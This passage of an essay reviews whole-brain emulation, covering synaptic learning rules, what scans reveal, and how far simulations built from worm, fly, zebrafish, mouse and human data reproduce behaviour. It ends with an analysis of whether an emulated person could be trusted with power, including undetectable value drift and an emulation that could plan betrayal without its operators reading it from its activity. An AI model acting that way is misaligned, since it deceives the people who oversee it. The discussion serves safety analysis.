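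Over tenths of a second to several seconds, synapses get weaker or stronger with use. In a standard model, which Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram developed in the 1990s, a synapse has a supply x of resources. Each spike uses a fraction u of what is left, and the supply recovers with a time constant τ_r:

effect of a spike = Aux,  dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ_r between spikes.

Here A is the effect the synapse would have if it used its full supply at once. If u is 0.5 and τ_r is 800 milliseconds, a spike arriving 100 milliseconds after the first has only 56% of the first spike's effect. The model fits many experiments well, but u and τ_r vary between types of synapse.

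Long-term plasticity changes synapses over minutes to hours, and the changes can last for years. In many models, the direction of a change depends on which cell fires first. If the sending cell fires s milliseconds before the receiving cell, the synapse's strength w rises by

Δw = A₊e^(−s/τ₊),

and if it fires s milliseconds after, the strength falls by A₋e^(−s/τ₋). The constants τ₊ and τ₋ are typically tens of milliseconds. This rule makes sense as a way of learning what causes what, since a cell that fires first may have helped to trigger the other. But it doesn't explain why the outcome also depends on how fast the cells fire and whether they fire in bursts. More elaborate rules consider several spikes at a time or simulate the calcium that flows into the synapse.

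Neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones over days and weeks, so an emulation needs rules for where new synapses can form and which ones disappear. A map of the synapses present at death doesn't contain those rules.

Neuromodulators affect all of these processes. They include hundreds of neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons release. Ordinary neurotransmitters are quickly cleared away, but neuropeptides have no dedicated clearance mechanism, so their effects can last as long as a mood or a bout of hunger. They also drift to cells that have no synapse with the cell that released them, forming what some neuroscientists call a second, chemical connectome, which a map of synapses would miss. Worms that lack particular neuropeptides have many behavioural defects, and in flies neuropeptides regulate feeding, aggression and sleep. In people, the neuropeptide oxytocin influences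 the bond between mothers and newborn children, so at least some of this chemistry directly affects what a person cares about.

Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also influence neural activity. Nobody knows how much of their behaviour an emulation would need.

### What a scan can read

Electron microscopes can show almost all of the brain's physical structure, including the thinnest axons, which are about 50 nanometres wide, and the vesicles inside a synapse. Structure sometimes indicates function. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Holler and others measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses in an electron microscope. They found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. If this holds across the human brain, engineers could estimate the strength of synapses from their size.

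Expansion microscopy can show some of the chemistry that electron microscopes miss, because researchers can attach fluorescent antibodies to chosen proteins. A recent version called LICONN distinguishes details about 20 nanometres apart in two directions and 50 in the third. Its developers traced neurons in the same tissue where they stained proteins that mark excitatory and inhibitory synapses. They also trained a program to predict the locations of some of these proteins from the tissue's structure alone, which could reduce the staining needed.

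| Process | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes (milliseconds) | Shows wiring, cell shape and synapse size, but not which channels a cell has | Can also stain for chosen channels and receptors |
| Short-term plasticity (up to seconds) | Shows vesicles, but not how readily they release or recover | Can stain some of the release machinery, but modellers must still infer the rates |
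| Long-term plasticity (minutes to hours) | Shows the result of past learning, but not the rule | Can stain proteins involved in learning, which gives clues to the rule |
| Rewiring (days to weeks) | Shows the connections at death | Shows the same, with some molecular detail |
| Neuromodulators and peptides | Reveals very little about which ones a cell uses | Can stain for chosen peptides and receptors, but not show how levels varied in life |
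| Glia | Shows their shape and position | Can also stain their proteins, including those in gap junctions |

So far, researchers have imaged only about 20 different proteins in one piece of expanded tissue, whereas people have several hundred genes for ion channels alone. Engineers would not need to stain for all of them if they could identify each cell's type and look up the channels typical of that type. But the crab studies suggest that the amount of a given channel in neurons of the same type can differ several-fold between individuals. Using the average for each channel could produce a cell that doesn't work, because a neuron with little of one channel may work only if it has plenty of another. If one working neuron has conductances of 1 and 9 for two channels and another has 9 and 1, their average is 5 and 5, which may not work.

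A scan of dead tissue cannot show a synapse changing, even at very high resolution. Modellers would have to learn the rules that govern these changes from other sources and use the scan only to decide which version of the rules applies to each cell.

### Why learning rules may be the harder problem

An experimenter can find an error in a model neuron's response to an input within seconds by comparing it with a real neuron's response. An error in a learning rule is harder to catch because it may have no visible effect for days, and by then it may have altered thousands of synapses.

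The timing rule above shows how such an error could build up. If A₊ equals A₋ and the two time constants are the same, cells that fire at random strengthen and weaken their synapse equally. If an emulation's A₊ is slightly too large, the synapse gets stronger even when there is nothing to learn. If this adds 0.1% a day, the synapse is 44% too strong after a year. If the daily errors were the same size but went up or down at random, the synapse would typically be off by only about 2%.

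Homeostatic plasticity would limit the neuron's total input but would not correct the relative strengths of its synapses. If the fault mainly strengthened synapses that were active during unpleasant events, those synapses would stay 44% too strong relative to the others. The emulation might become more fearful, avoid people, and so miss the friendly encounters that would have corrected its fear.

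Forgetting could stop the drift. Suppose that learning strengthens a synapse at a rate r and that the added strength fades with a time constant T. Then

dw/dt = r − w/T,

and w settles at rT. If r is 1% too high, w ends up 1% too high and stays there. Whether errors accumulate therefore depends on how strongly something pulls synapses back towards their proper values, and the memories and habits that make up a person's character are the ones that fade least.

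Measuring the rules is also slow. An experimenter has to know a neuron's type, chemical state and inputs, and then find out how its synapses have changed hours later. The most detailed ways of measuring a cell's molecules destroy it, so each neuron can be measured this way only once. Human neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature, and in a dish they have no hormones, sleep or body, so a rule that fits them may not fit a brain in ordinary life.

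### Drugs, sleep and genes

People who think the learning rules are the harder problem often point out, with examples of varying quality, that small chemical changes alter learning and personality, while ongoing thought can survive the loss of a large part of the brain.

Benzodiazepines are among the clearest examples of drugs that affect the mind by changing chemical signaling between neurons. These sedatives strengthen the effect of the brain's main inhibitory neurotransmitter. Patients who receive one before a medical procedure can often follow instructions and answer questions, yet remember little of the procedure afterwards. Antidepressants that raise serotonin levels between neurons can change how people respond emotionally, though it is hard to tell whether their personality has changed or their depression has lifted.

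Sleep loss also impairs memory, partly because the brain consolidates new memories during sleep. But tired people pay less attention to what they are supposed to learn, so some of the impairment is a fault in ongoing thought.

The most popular genetic example, a common variant of the COMT gene, is weak. The gene codes for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, and the variant changes one amino acid in that enzyme, which supposedly affects how people think. But a common variant of a single gene usually has at most a tiny effect on anything as complex as a style of thinking, and many early claims of larger effects have failed to replicate in larger samples.

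Rare mutations that disable a gene provide better evidence. In fragile X syndrome, cells stop making one protein, which usually causes intellectual disability and often anxiety. In mice without this protein, a form of long-term synaptic weakening in the hippocampus is exaggerated. Losing this one molecule therefore changes a learning rule, although it also affects how the brain develops.

The evidence that ongoing thought can survive brain damage also needs careful interpretation. In 1953, a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could still hold a conversation and do well on intelligence tests, but he formed almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. Some people who have a whole hemisphere removed in childhood to treat epilepsy grow up able to talk and reason well. But they adapt over years by learning, which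 relies on plasticity that a frozen emulation would lack.

Injuries can also change a person's values. People with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes can have normal intelligence but be unusually willing to approve of harming one person to save several. A few drinks also alter thought within an hour, and this effect doesn't depend on a learning rule.

The examples therefore suggest that errors are dangerous when they change vast numbers of synapses in the same way, whether they affect learning or ongoing activity. A drug or a missing protein has this effect, whereas an injury removes one part of the brain and leaves the rest working normally. Engineers would make the same kind of error if they used one wrong constant for a whole class of synapses. Experience with antidepressants suggests that some of these errors would be tolerable. Millions of people take such drugs, and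 their families don't usually conclude that they have lost their scruples. But a patient can stop taking a drug that disagrees with them, while a wrong constant would keep affecting an emulation until somebody found it.

The rules by which synapses change are probably much the same in everyone, apart from differences in people's proteins, even though the wiring that stores each person's memories is unique. Researchers might therefore need to work out the rules only once for every emulation, using cultured cells and small animals. They could test the rules by checking whether an emulated animal learns as its original did. However, a fruit fly lives for only about two months, so a rule could pass a test that lasted a fly's whole life and still go wrong over a human decade.

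## What simulations built from mapped nervous systems reproduce

No one has run such a test on a simulated fly, because nearly every model built from a mapped nervous system is frozen. Researchers can still use frozen models to learn how much of an animal's behaviour follows from its wiring. When a model fails, they can sometimes add a missing detail and see whether that fixes the problem.

### The worm

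The 1986 wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* combines data from parts of several animals, so it doesn't describe any single worm. Later maps showed that 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

Randi and colleagues (2023) tested how well the worm's wiring predicts how signals travel between neurons. They used light to activate one neuron at a time and watched the others through a microscope, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also signal through neuropeptides. Biologists have identified 461 pairings of worm neuropeptides and receptors, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that accounts for neuropeptides.

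BAAIWorm (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most detailed models of the worm C. elegans. It simulates 136 of the roughly 300 neurons, divides each into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, and includes 14 types of ion channel. The neurons drive a simulated body with 96 muscles, whose movements change what the sensory neurons detect. Zhao and colleagues checked five model neurons against electrical recordings and set the constants of the other neurons by grouping them with neurons of similar function. They had no measurements for most synapses, so they used a program to adjust the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings.

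The simulated worm crawls in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical. The correlations between its neurons typically differ from those in the recordings by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1 (a mean squared error of 0.076). This match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because the program had tuned the synapses to reproduce recorded activity. The model leaves out more than half of the neurons, along with neuropeptides and learning. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes it as a model of one kind of behaviour rather than a complete digital worm.

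Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks to forecast worms' brain activity from recordings of 284 animals, without using the wiring. The forecasts were accurate for up to about 20 seconds. In the type of network that gained most from extra data, doubling the recordings cut the error by about 36%. On that trend, extending the forecasts from 20 time steps to 180 (about two minutes) would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. This estimate assumes that the only obstacle is a shortage of data. If chaos or noise in the worm's brain also limits the forecasts, extra recordings will eventually stop helping.

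### What the fly model's 91% measures

The best-known model of a whole fly brain is much simpler than BAAIWorm. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,000 neurons from the map of a female fruit fly's brain. They modeled every neuron as an identical leaky integrate-and-fire unit. The number of synapses between two cells set the strength of their connection, and the predicted neurotransmitter determined whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory. They took nearly all the constants from earlier work on flies and adjusted only one, the voltage change that a single synapse causes.

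The model has no gap junctions, neuropeptides, hunger or learning, and its neurons fire only when stimulated. It still reproduces the first step of feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made MN9 fire in every run. After the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations.

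In the model, a group of taste neurons called Ir94e inhibited MN9, although biologists had thought these neurons attracted flies to food. When Shiu and colleagues activated them in living flies, the flies extended their proboscis less often in response to weak sugar, as predicted, but still responded to strong sugar.

Across 164 predictions that the researchers could check, 91% agreed with experiments. These were predictions about circuits, such as whether a certain neuron responds to water or whether activating it makes the fly extend its proboscis. Many came from a screen in which the researchers activated 106 types of neuron one at a time:

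| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types moved the proboscis, so always predicting "no movement" would have been right 87% of the time. The better evidence is that 10 of the 11 types predicted to move the proboscis did so. Outside this screen, the model's accuracy was 84%.

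The 91% therefore doesn't measure how closely a simulated fly behaves like a real one, although some sources quote it that way. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), for example, calls it the "behavior accuracy" of a later model with a body.

Some of the wrong predictions have likely explanations. A neuron type called Phantom triggers feeding in flies but not in the model. It probably works by silencing another inhibitory neuron, which would allow a third neuron to fire. The model can't reproduce this because the other inhibitory neuron is already silent. Another type, Usnea, seems to work through neuropeptides. Disabling a gene that Usnea needs to make them had the same effect on feeding as silencing the whole cell.

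Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system. They took the connections from the wiring map and set 734 missing constants by training the network to detect motion in videos. The trained network then predicted the responses of many of the real neurons to moving images, although the researchers had not fitted it to recordings of those neurons. This approach depends on knowing what a circuit is for. Engineers can train a model of a visual system to detect motion, but they have no comparable task for the circuits that make one person more forgiving than another.

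### A fly brain in a simulated body

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company's announcement that it had "uploaded" a fly drew wide attention. Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), more modestly describes the project as an integration of published parts: the brain model by Shiu and colleagues, the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues, and NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints.

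The simulated brain controls the legs indirectly, through a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the rest of the body. The program reads their activity every 15 milliseconds. One sets the walking speed, for example, and two others steer. A separate controller, trained to imitate walking flies, works out how to move each leg. The team chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects the body. Eon Systems calls the visual input "somewhat decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does, and says that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

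Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* why a simulated body's walking is poor evidence that its brain model is accurate. They connected a network based on the worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked realistically, although worms have no legs. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said that a random network connected to the body in the same way as Eon's might also produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, who heads engineering at Eon, told The Transmitter it was fair to say that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

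These criticisms apply mainly to the walking. The feeding and grooming circuits come from the earlier brain model, whose predictions researchers had tested in living flies. But the video adds little to that evidence, because viewers can't tell from it whether the simulated brain's commands would be good enough without the trained controller.

### Maps that include the nerve cord

Eon had to use a trained controller partly because its map covered only the brain. The neurons that control a fly's legs and wings are in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Two newer maps cover both the brain and the nerve cord. One, called BANC, comes from a female fly. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) presents the other, which comes from a male. The male map has about 166,700 neurons and 125 million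 synaptic connections, and it took 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a way to run the whole network on one reprogrammable chip.

Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, ran both maps as networks of integrate-and-fire neurons in simulated bodies, with no trained link between the motor neurons and the joints. Several local functions still appeared. Sugar on the proboscis activated the feeding motor neuron. When something pushed a leg joint, motor neurons resisted the push, and this reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests in which Muñoz Arias changed the muscles' properties or replaced the muscles with motors.

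But the simulated flies could not stand or walk on six legs, and in free flight they tipped over within about a quarter of a second. They flew only when Muñoz Arias added a separately trained flight controller, which the connectome could steer. Even the leg rhythm appeared only in a version where neurons exchanged smoothly varying firing rates, not in the spiking version.

A leg rhythm is weak evidence that a model has captured the fly's wiring. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, simulated the leg circuits of two male flies and randomly rewired versions of them, searching for the best settings for each network separately. Many rewired networks were more rhythmic than the originals. Muñoz Arias found that rewiring often destroyed the rhythm, but kept the settings fixed when comparing networks. A rhythm can therefore seem to depend on the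 exact wiring only because researchers did not retune the rewired networks.

The real wiring coordinated opposing muscles, such as those that bend and straighten a joint, better than rewired versions did. Guan and colleagues scored how strongly the two sides alternated, with 1 meaning perfect alternation and negative scores meaning both sides were active together. The two real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17, while their rewired versions reached at most about 0.15 and 0.08. In the real wiring, a neuron that excites one muscle group usually inhibits the opposing group through an intermediate cell. When the researchers swapped inputs between opposing groups but kept the strength of each motor neuron's input nearly the same, the alternation disappeared.

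These results support the idea that connectomes contain specific instructions for movement, but they also show how much simulations depend on what modellers add. In the original brain model, stimulating sugar neurons 200 times a second makes MN9 fire about 93 times a second. Muñoz Arias got about half that response from BANC. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) also used BANC, with the same neuron equations and strength per synapse, but reported 1.9 spikes a second. Both teams used data from the same fly, so the difference must come from choices such as which detected synapses to count and which neurons to stimulate.

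### Following a smell and learning to avoid it

Minnick and colleagues reported the most impressive behaviour so far from an untrained connectome. They put their network in a simulated fly body and let it search nine arenas for 32 odour sources, many behind walls. The fly reached 30.25 sources on average, compared with 5.8 when they rewired the network but kept each neuron's number of connections.

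However, a hand-written rule, rather than the network, compared the odour on the fly's left and right and turned the body accordingly. The network's main contribution to this rule was one number, which the researchers call valence. It measures how strongly the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, favours approaching an odour over avoiding it. Muñoz Arias rebuilt the system to test whether the rest of the network mattered.

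| Average number of sources reached, out of 32 | Real wiring | Rewired | Mushroom body removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, by Minnick and colleagues | 30.25 | 5.8 | 3.45 |
| Rebuilt version, by Muñoz Arias | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Rebuilt version with valence fixed at +1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

When all three networks received the same valence, they did about equally well. With the odour rule switched off, the fly with the real wiring reached only 1.9 sources, the same as a random walk. Minnick and colleagues had found a similar effect in a smaller test and acknowledged that their results don't show that the connectome computes the turn. The wiring evidently produces a suitable valence, but the fly navigates by rules the programmers wrote.

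The same project went further than most by adding a form of learning. In real flies, a punishing experience releases dopamine, which weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body that come from Kenyon cells, the neurons that represent the current smell. As a result, the fly learns to avoid that smell. Minnick and colleagues programmed this rule into the network and paired an odour with a simulated punishment. All 20 simulated flies reached the odour's source before training, and none did afterwards.

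At first, though, the simulated flies had not learned an association. They avoided the odour just as strongly if they had received the punishment without it. This happened because the model's Kenyon cells were too active. In a living fly, 5% to 10% of these cells respond to a given smell, but in the model 68% fired, and they kept firing after the smell was gone. The punishment therefore weakened the same synapses whether or not the odour was present.

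The researchers traced the excess activity to one class of synapse in an earlier stage of the smell pathway. In living flies, the cells that form these synapses pass on much of their excitation through gap junctions, which the map doesn't record, and the model treated their chemical synapses as strongly excitatory. When the researchers reduced the strength of these synapses to 15%, about 7% of Kenyon cells responded to a typical odour. Simulated flies punished without the odour then still approached it, while those punished with it stayed away.

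Here a single wrong constant, applied to a whole class of synapses, produced a broader aversion where the flies should have learned about one smell. The learning rule itself was reasonable. The trained flies showed the expected avoidance, so the fault showed up only in the comparison with unpaired punishment.

### Forecasting a zebrafish's brain activity

A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent head, so a microscope can record most of its brain at once. Nobody has finished its connectome, so modellers have relied mostly on recordings, except in a few small regions. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) built a simple model from about 3,000 mapped brainstem neurons that help hold the eyes still. Although the wiring came from one fish, the model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish.

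ZAPBench, a benchmark released in 2025, tests forecasts of activity across nearly the whole brain of a fish. It contains two hours of recordings from more than 70,000 neurons, taken about once a second while the fish responded to moving patterns, flashes and other images. A forecasting program receives a stretch of the recording and predicts what comes next. Its score is the average absolute difference between predicted and actual brightness, so lower is better. The benchmark excludes one of the nine experimental conditions from training to test whether programs can handle new situations.

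Immer and colleagues (2025) trained a forecasting program directly on the microscope's video, without first picking out individual neurons. It beat programs that used each neuron's activity when both were given a short stretch of the past, but not when they were given a longer one. In the condition it had never seen, its forecasts generalised better one step ahead than over longer periods. Training it on two other fish first did not help, although Zanichelli and colleagues caution that one failed attempt is weak evidence about whether forecasts can transfer between individuals.

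Even a program with a perfect score on the benchmark would be a simulation rather than an emulation, and the recordings, at one frame a second, are far too slow to show individual spikes. The benchmark will become more useful for emulation when researchers finish the connectome of the same fish, because they can then test whether knowing the wiring improves the forecasts, and by how much.

### Mouse and human simulations

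The largest detailed wiring map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain's volume. The map, from the MICrONS project, contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses, but people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The researchers had also recorded the activity of many of the same cells while the mouse was alive. Such paired data are rare, and modellers need them to learn how a neuron's structure relates to its activity.

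Larger simulations depend on wiring that nobody has mapped synapse by synapse. According to the Allen Institute, researchers have built a 230,000-neuron model of a column of mouse visual cortex. In 2025, a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. An algorithm generated the connections from what biologists know about typical cells and regions. The result resembles a typical mouse cortex, not that of a particular mouse, and the run mainly showed that the computer could handle a network of that size.

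The largest human brain simulation, by Lu and colleagues (2024), had 86 billion simple neurons, as many as a real brain, and ran on about 14,000 graphics processors. Each simulated second took about two minutes. The network had at most 48 trillion synapses, compared with an estimated 170 trillion in a human brain, and the researchers estimated the links between regions from MRI scans, which cannot show individual synapses. After they fitted the model to a person's brain scans, it reproduced the slow changes in blood oxygen seen at rest. Each point in such a scan averages over a huge number of neurons, so networks that differ greatly in detail could produce the same result.

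A detailed map of a human brain is much further away. The largest piece that researchers have imaged finely enough to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues published their review in 2025, proofreaders had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that piece.

### Why a connectome leaves activity undetermined

A small calculation shows why a complete map is not enough. Suppose that a neuron's activity x depends on an outside input I and on feedback from its own output through a connection of strength w. Let g be the neuron's gain, or how strongly it responds to what it receives:

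x = g(wx + I), which gives x = gI/(1 − gw).

The connectome gives the strength w of a neuron's connection to itself, say 0.5, but not the neuron's gain g. With an input of 1, the neuron's activity is 2 if the gain is 1 and 18 if the gain is 1.8, even though the wiring is the same. But someone who recorded an activity of 18 could calculate that g = 18/(0.5 × 18 + 1) = 1.8.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) created a large artificial "teacher" network and a "student" network with the same connections but neurons with different properties. They trained the student to perform the same task as the teacher. The student often succeeded with internal activity quite different from the teacher's, so the connectome and a correct output together did not determine what the neurons were doing.

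They then trained the student to also match the activity of a small sample of the teacher's neurons. With enough neurons in the sample, the student's other neurons began to match the teacher's too, although no recordings of those neurons were used in training. This works because neurons in a network influence one another and their activity tends to follow a limited number of shared patterns. The number of recordings needed depends mainly on the number of these patterns rather than the size of the network. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also showed how to choose the most informative neurons to record.

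This is encouraging for emulation, since nobody expects to record every neuron in a human brain. But the student and teacher used the same kind of equations, whereas a real brain has neuropeptides and other mechanisms that a model may lack, and no choice of gains would make up for all of them. The patterns also have to appear during the recording, so a circuit that is active only in rare situations might contribute nothing. As with the lobster circuits, a model could closely match normal activity and still have the wrong constants.

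### Chaos, noise or missing parameters?

Most of the explained failures come from missing or wrong parameters. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways with known functions. Without any additions, only seven worked as they do in the animal. One that failed was the pathway in which a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers the muscles for an escape jump. In a living fly, gap junctions help to carry this signal. When the researchers added a connection to represent them, the jump motor neuron fired once for each giant fibre spike.

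Two steering neurons failed for another reason. In a real fly, they cause turns by reducing activity on one side of the body, but the model's legs had no ongoing activity to reduce. When the researchers added weak background input to every neuron, stimulating the two had roughly the right effect, although one result narrowly missed the threshold set in advance. Such failures are unlikely to be due to chance, because when the researchers stimulated one region at a time, responses elsewhere barely changed between runs with different random inputs.

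The inability to walk or fly is harder to explain. Muñoz Arias suggests that synapse counts are a poor substitute for synaptic strengths, that neuromodulation and most gap junctions are missing, and that the simulated body may move differently from a real one. In free flight, for instance, the model's body slows its own rotation several times faster than a fly's does. No one has decisively tested any of these explanations.

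The experiments behind these results were poorly suited to detecting the effects of chaos and noise, so they don't show that either is harmless. Most of the fly models use integrate-and-fire neurons, which can damp small errors that real neurons might amplify, and leave out the random synaptic failures that caused most of the noise in the simulated rat cortex. The tests also measure whether a neuron responds or a fly reaches its food, outcomes that many different spike patterns could produce. Chaos or noise is more likely to limit the accuracy of forecasts like those in ZAPBench. Researchers could estimate this noise ceiling by showing a fish the same images many times.

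So far, simulations have mostly reproduced brief responses that depend heavily on wiring, such as extending the proboscis to sugar or resisting a push. Evolution has shaped these circuits to work in every fly, so reproducing the responses is weak evidence that a model can copy an individual. The simulated fly that learned to avoid an odour did so during the simulation, and nobody knows what the mapped fly had learned during her life.

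Researchers could test whether a simulation reproduces what an animal has learned by training some flies to avoid one odour and others to avoid a second, then mapping their brains. Someone who didn't know how each fly had been trained would build the models and check which odour each simulated fly avoided. The test might well fail with current maps, because modellers infer the strength of a connection from the number of contacts between two cells, and learning can weaken those contacts without removing any. A model could therefore include all of a trained fly's connections but not reproduce what it learned.

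## What an emulation must preserve to be trusted

A simulated fly that avoided the right odour would have kept one memory. An emulated human would have to keep much more of the original before anyone could trust it with real power. The hope of getting safe AI this way rests on four premises:

1. The person whose brain engineers copy is trustworthy.
2. The emulation keeps that person's dispositions, so it makes the same choices about as often in the same circumstances.
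3. Those dispositions survive life as software, where operators can copy the emulation, isolate it, speed it up or give it great power.
4. They survive enhancement, if someone modifies the emulation to make it more intelligent than any human.

Using emulations as careful workers requires only the first three conditions, while turning one into a superintelligence requires all four. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. More accurate copying helps only with preserving the person's dispositions, so even a perfect copy could fail to meet the other three conditions.

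### Choosing whom to copy

Employers, courts and voters already judge people's character by their past conduct. Someone who has kept difficult promises for forty years has a longer record than any newly trained AI. Human vices are also familiar, and institutions have had centuries to develop safeguards against them.

*3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, argues that uploads would not be aligned with humanity or with one another, because people are not aligned with one another. A loyal friend can be ruthless towards strangers, and sincere believers have tortured people to save their souls. A perfect copy would keep these traits. A person's good record also comes from a life in which other people could usually stop them from doing serious harm.

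Scanning destroys the brain, so developers would have few volunteers to choose from. They could copy several people and rely on the emulations to restrain one another, as people do now. But whoever controls the computers could pause or delete any emulation that objected.

The LessWrong memo on emulation and the AI transition questions whether an emulated human would be more trustworthy than other AI, since developers can inspect a language model's internal states and will have put far more effort into testing it. An emulation's operators could also record every simulated spike, but Linssen and Koene point out that nobody yet has a general way to read what spikes mean, so the recording would not reveal whether the emulation was planning a betrayal.

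### Errors that change a person's choices

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, considered how to tell a powerful AI to upload someone without driving them mad. He took for granted that chaos rules out an exact copy and asked which differences are acceptable. In his definition, a simulation is adequate if relying on it is expected to produce nearly as much value as relying on the original:

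|E(value from simulation) − E(value from original)| < ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. This definition depends on what people care about. A brain also "computes" whether the number of synaptic signals so far is odd or even, for example, and a single missing signal would make that answer wrong, but nobody would mind.

By this standard, differences in spike timing can do harm only if they change the odds of a choice. In the simple decision model P(A) = Φ(d/s), d/s might be the number of standard deviations by which honesty outweighs temptation. The table shows the effect of an emulation error that reduces that number by 0.5.

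| The person's lead | The person gives in | The emulation gives in | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% of the time | 69% | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 times |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 times |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 4,300 | 7.3 times |

The same small error increases the probability of the rarest actions by the largest factor. Testers would struggle to measure a change from 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 4,300, but the same error would change a 50% probability to 69%, which about 100 trials each of the person and the emulation would probably reveal. Testers could therefore look for bias in close decisions and infer its effect on rare actions. This would fail if the error lay in a circuit that becomes active only under severe temptation.

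Yudkowsky gives the example of a slight, systematic error in how the simulation models serotonin that turns the upload into a psychopath. He hoped engineers could test faithfulness on individual neurons, or at most on a couple of connected columns of cortex. Testing whole brains might mean creating millions of simulated people and deleting them seconds later. But if every synapse released slightly too much serotonin, each might pass its test while the shared error changed the person, so engineers would also need to check the average error across each class of synapse.

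In a comment on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested testing behaviour instead. One AI would build the model, and an equally capable one would try to distinguish it from the original. Christiano thought a powerful AI could probably learn to spot any really important difference, but expected Yudkowsky to consider this too hard to rely on.

Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, proposes a score for such tests. If a judge correctly picks out the copy a fraction a of the time, the judge's advantage over guessing is

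|2a − 1|.

A judge who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5, and one who can only guess has an advantage of 0. The advantage depends on who is judging and for how long. A stranger might notice nothing in five minutes, while a spouse might become suspicious after a month. Brunet knows of no study in which judges interacted with a copy of a particular person for weeks or months.

Brunet's proposed standard, like behavioural fidelity, applies to each situation separately, so a match in overall rates is not enough. For example, two people might forgive equally often, although one forgives mainly strangers and the other only friends. A copy of one that forgave like the other would have the wrong character, even though its overall rate of forgiveness was correct.

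Engineers may also find intelligence easier to reproduce than character. The cortex is fairly uniform, and testing whether a model of it solves problems is easier than testing whether it gets angry at the right times. If engineers got the cortex working first and only approximated the deeper structures that help drive emotion, the emulation might reason well but lack much of what made the original person kind.

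### Ordinary change and value drift

Families usually still regard someone who is tired, grieving or ill as the same person, but less often someone who has lost their moral character. Brunet cites a survey of 248 people caring for patients with neurodegenerative diseases, in which moral changes were the main reason caregivers felt that a patient had become someone else, ahead of memory loss. The survey measured caregivers' perceptions rather than what makes someone the same person, but it suggests that an emulation with gaps in its memory might be more acceptable than one with damaged moral character.

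The LessWrong memo warns that uploading may produce someone who is "effectively drunk or insane". Severe insanity might be less dangerous to other people, though terrible for the emulation, because operators would probably notice it at once and give the emulation no power. The equivalent of mild drunkenness would be harder to detect, because the emulation might speak fluently, remember its childhood and insist that it felt fine while misjudging risks. A drunk person's friends know how they behave when sober, and drunkenness wears off overnight, whereas the effects of a wrong constant in the simulation would persist. Linssen and Koene add that low-fidelity emulations could have mental disorders not found in nature, which no psychiatrist would have learned to recognise.

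Value drift is a gradual change in what someone cares about, and it happens to everyone. Suppose that one of a person's traits normally changes by about σ in a year, in a random direction, while a faulty learning rule pushes the emulation's trait by b a year in one direction. After t years, the normal change is about σ√t and the faulty change is bt. The two are equal when

t = (σ/b)².

If b is half of σ, the fault will have produced half as much change as ordinary life after one year, the same amount after four years, and two and a half times as much after 25 years. An emulation could therefore stay well within the person's normal range during early tests and drift outside it later.

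Asking the emulation whether its values have drifted would not help much. People tend to approve of who they have become, partly because they judge the change by their new values. But operators could restart a copy saved on the first day and ask what it thinks of its successor's decisions. The early copy would share any faults present at the start, but not the later drift. It might also object to real moral progress, much as some people at twenty would have objected to the opinions they hold at fifty.

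### Copying, isolation, speed and power

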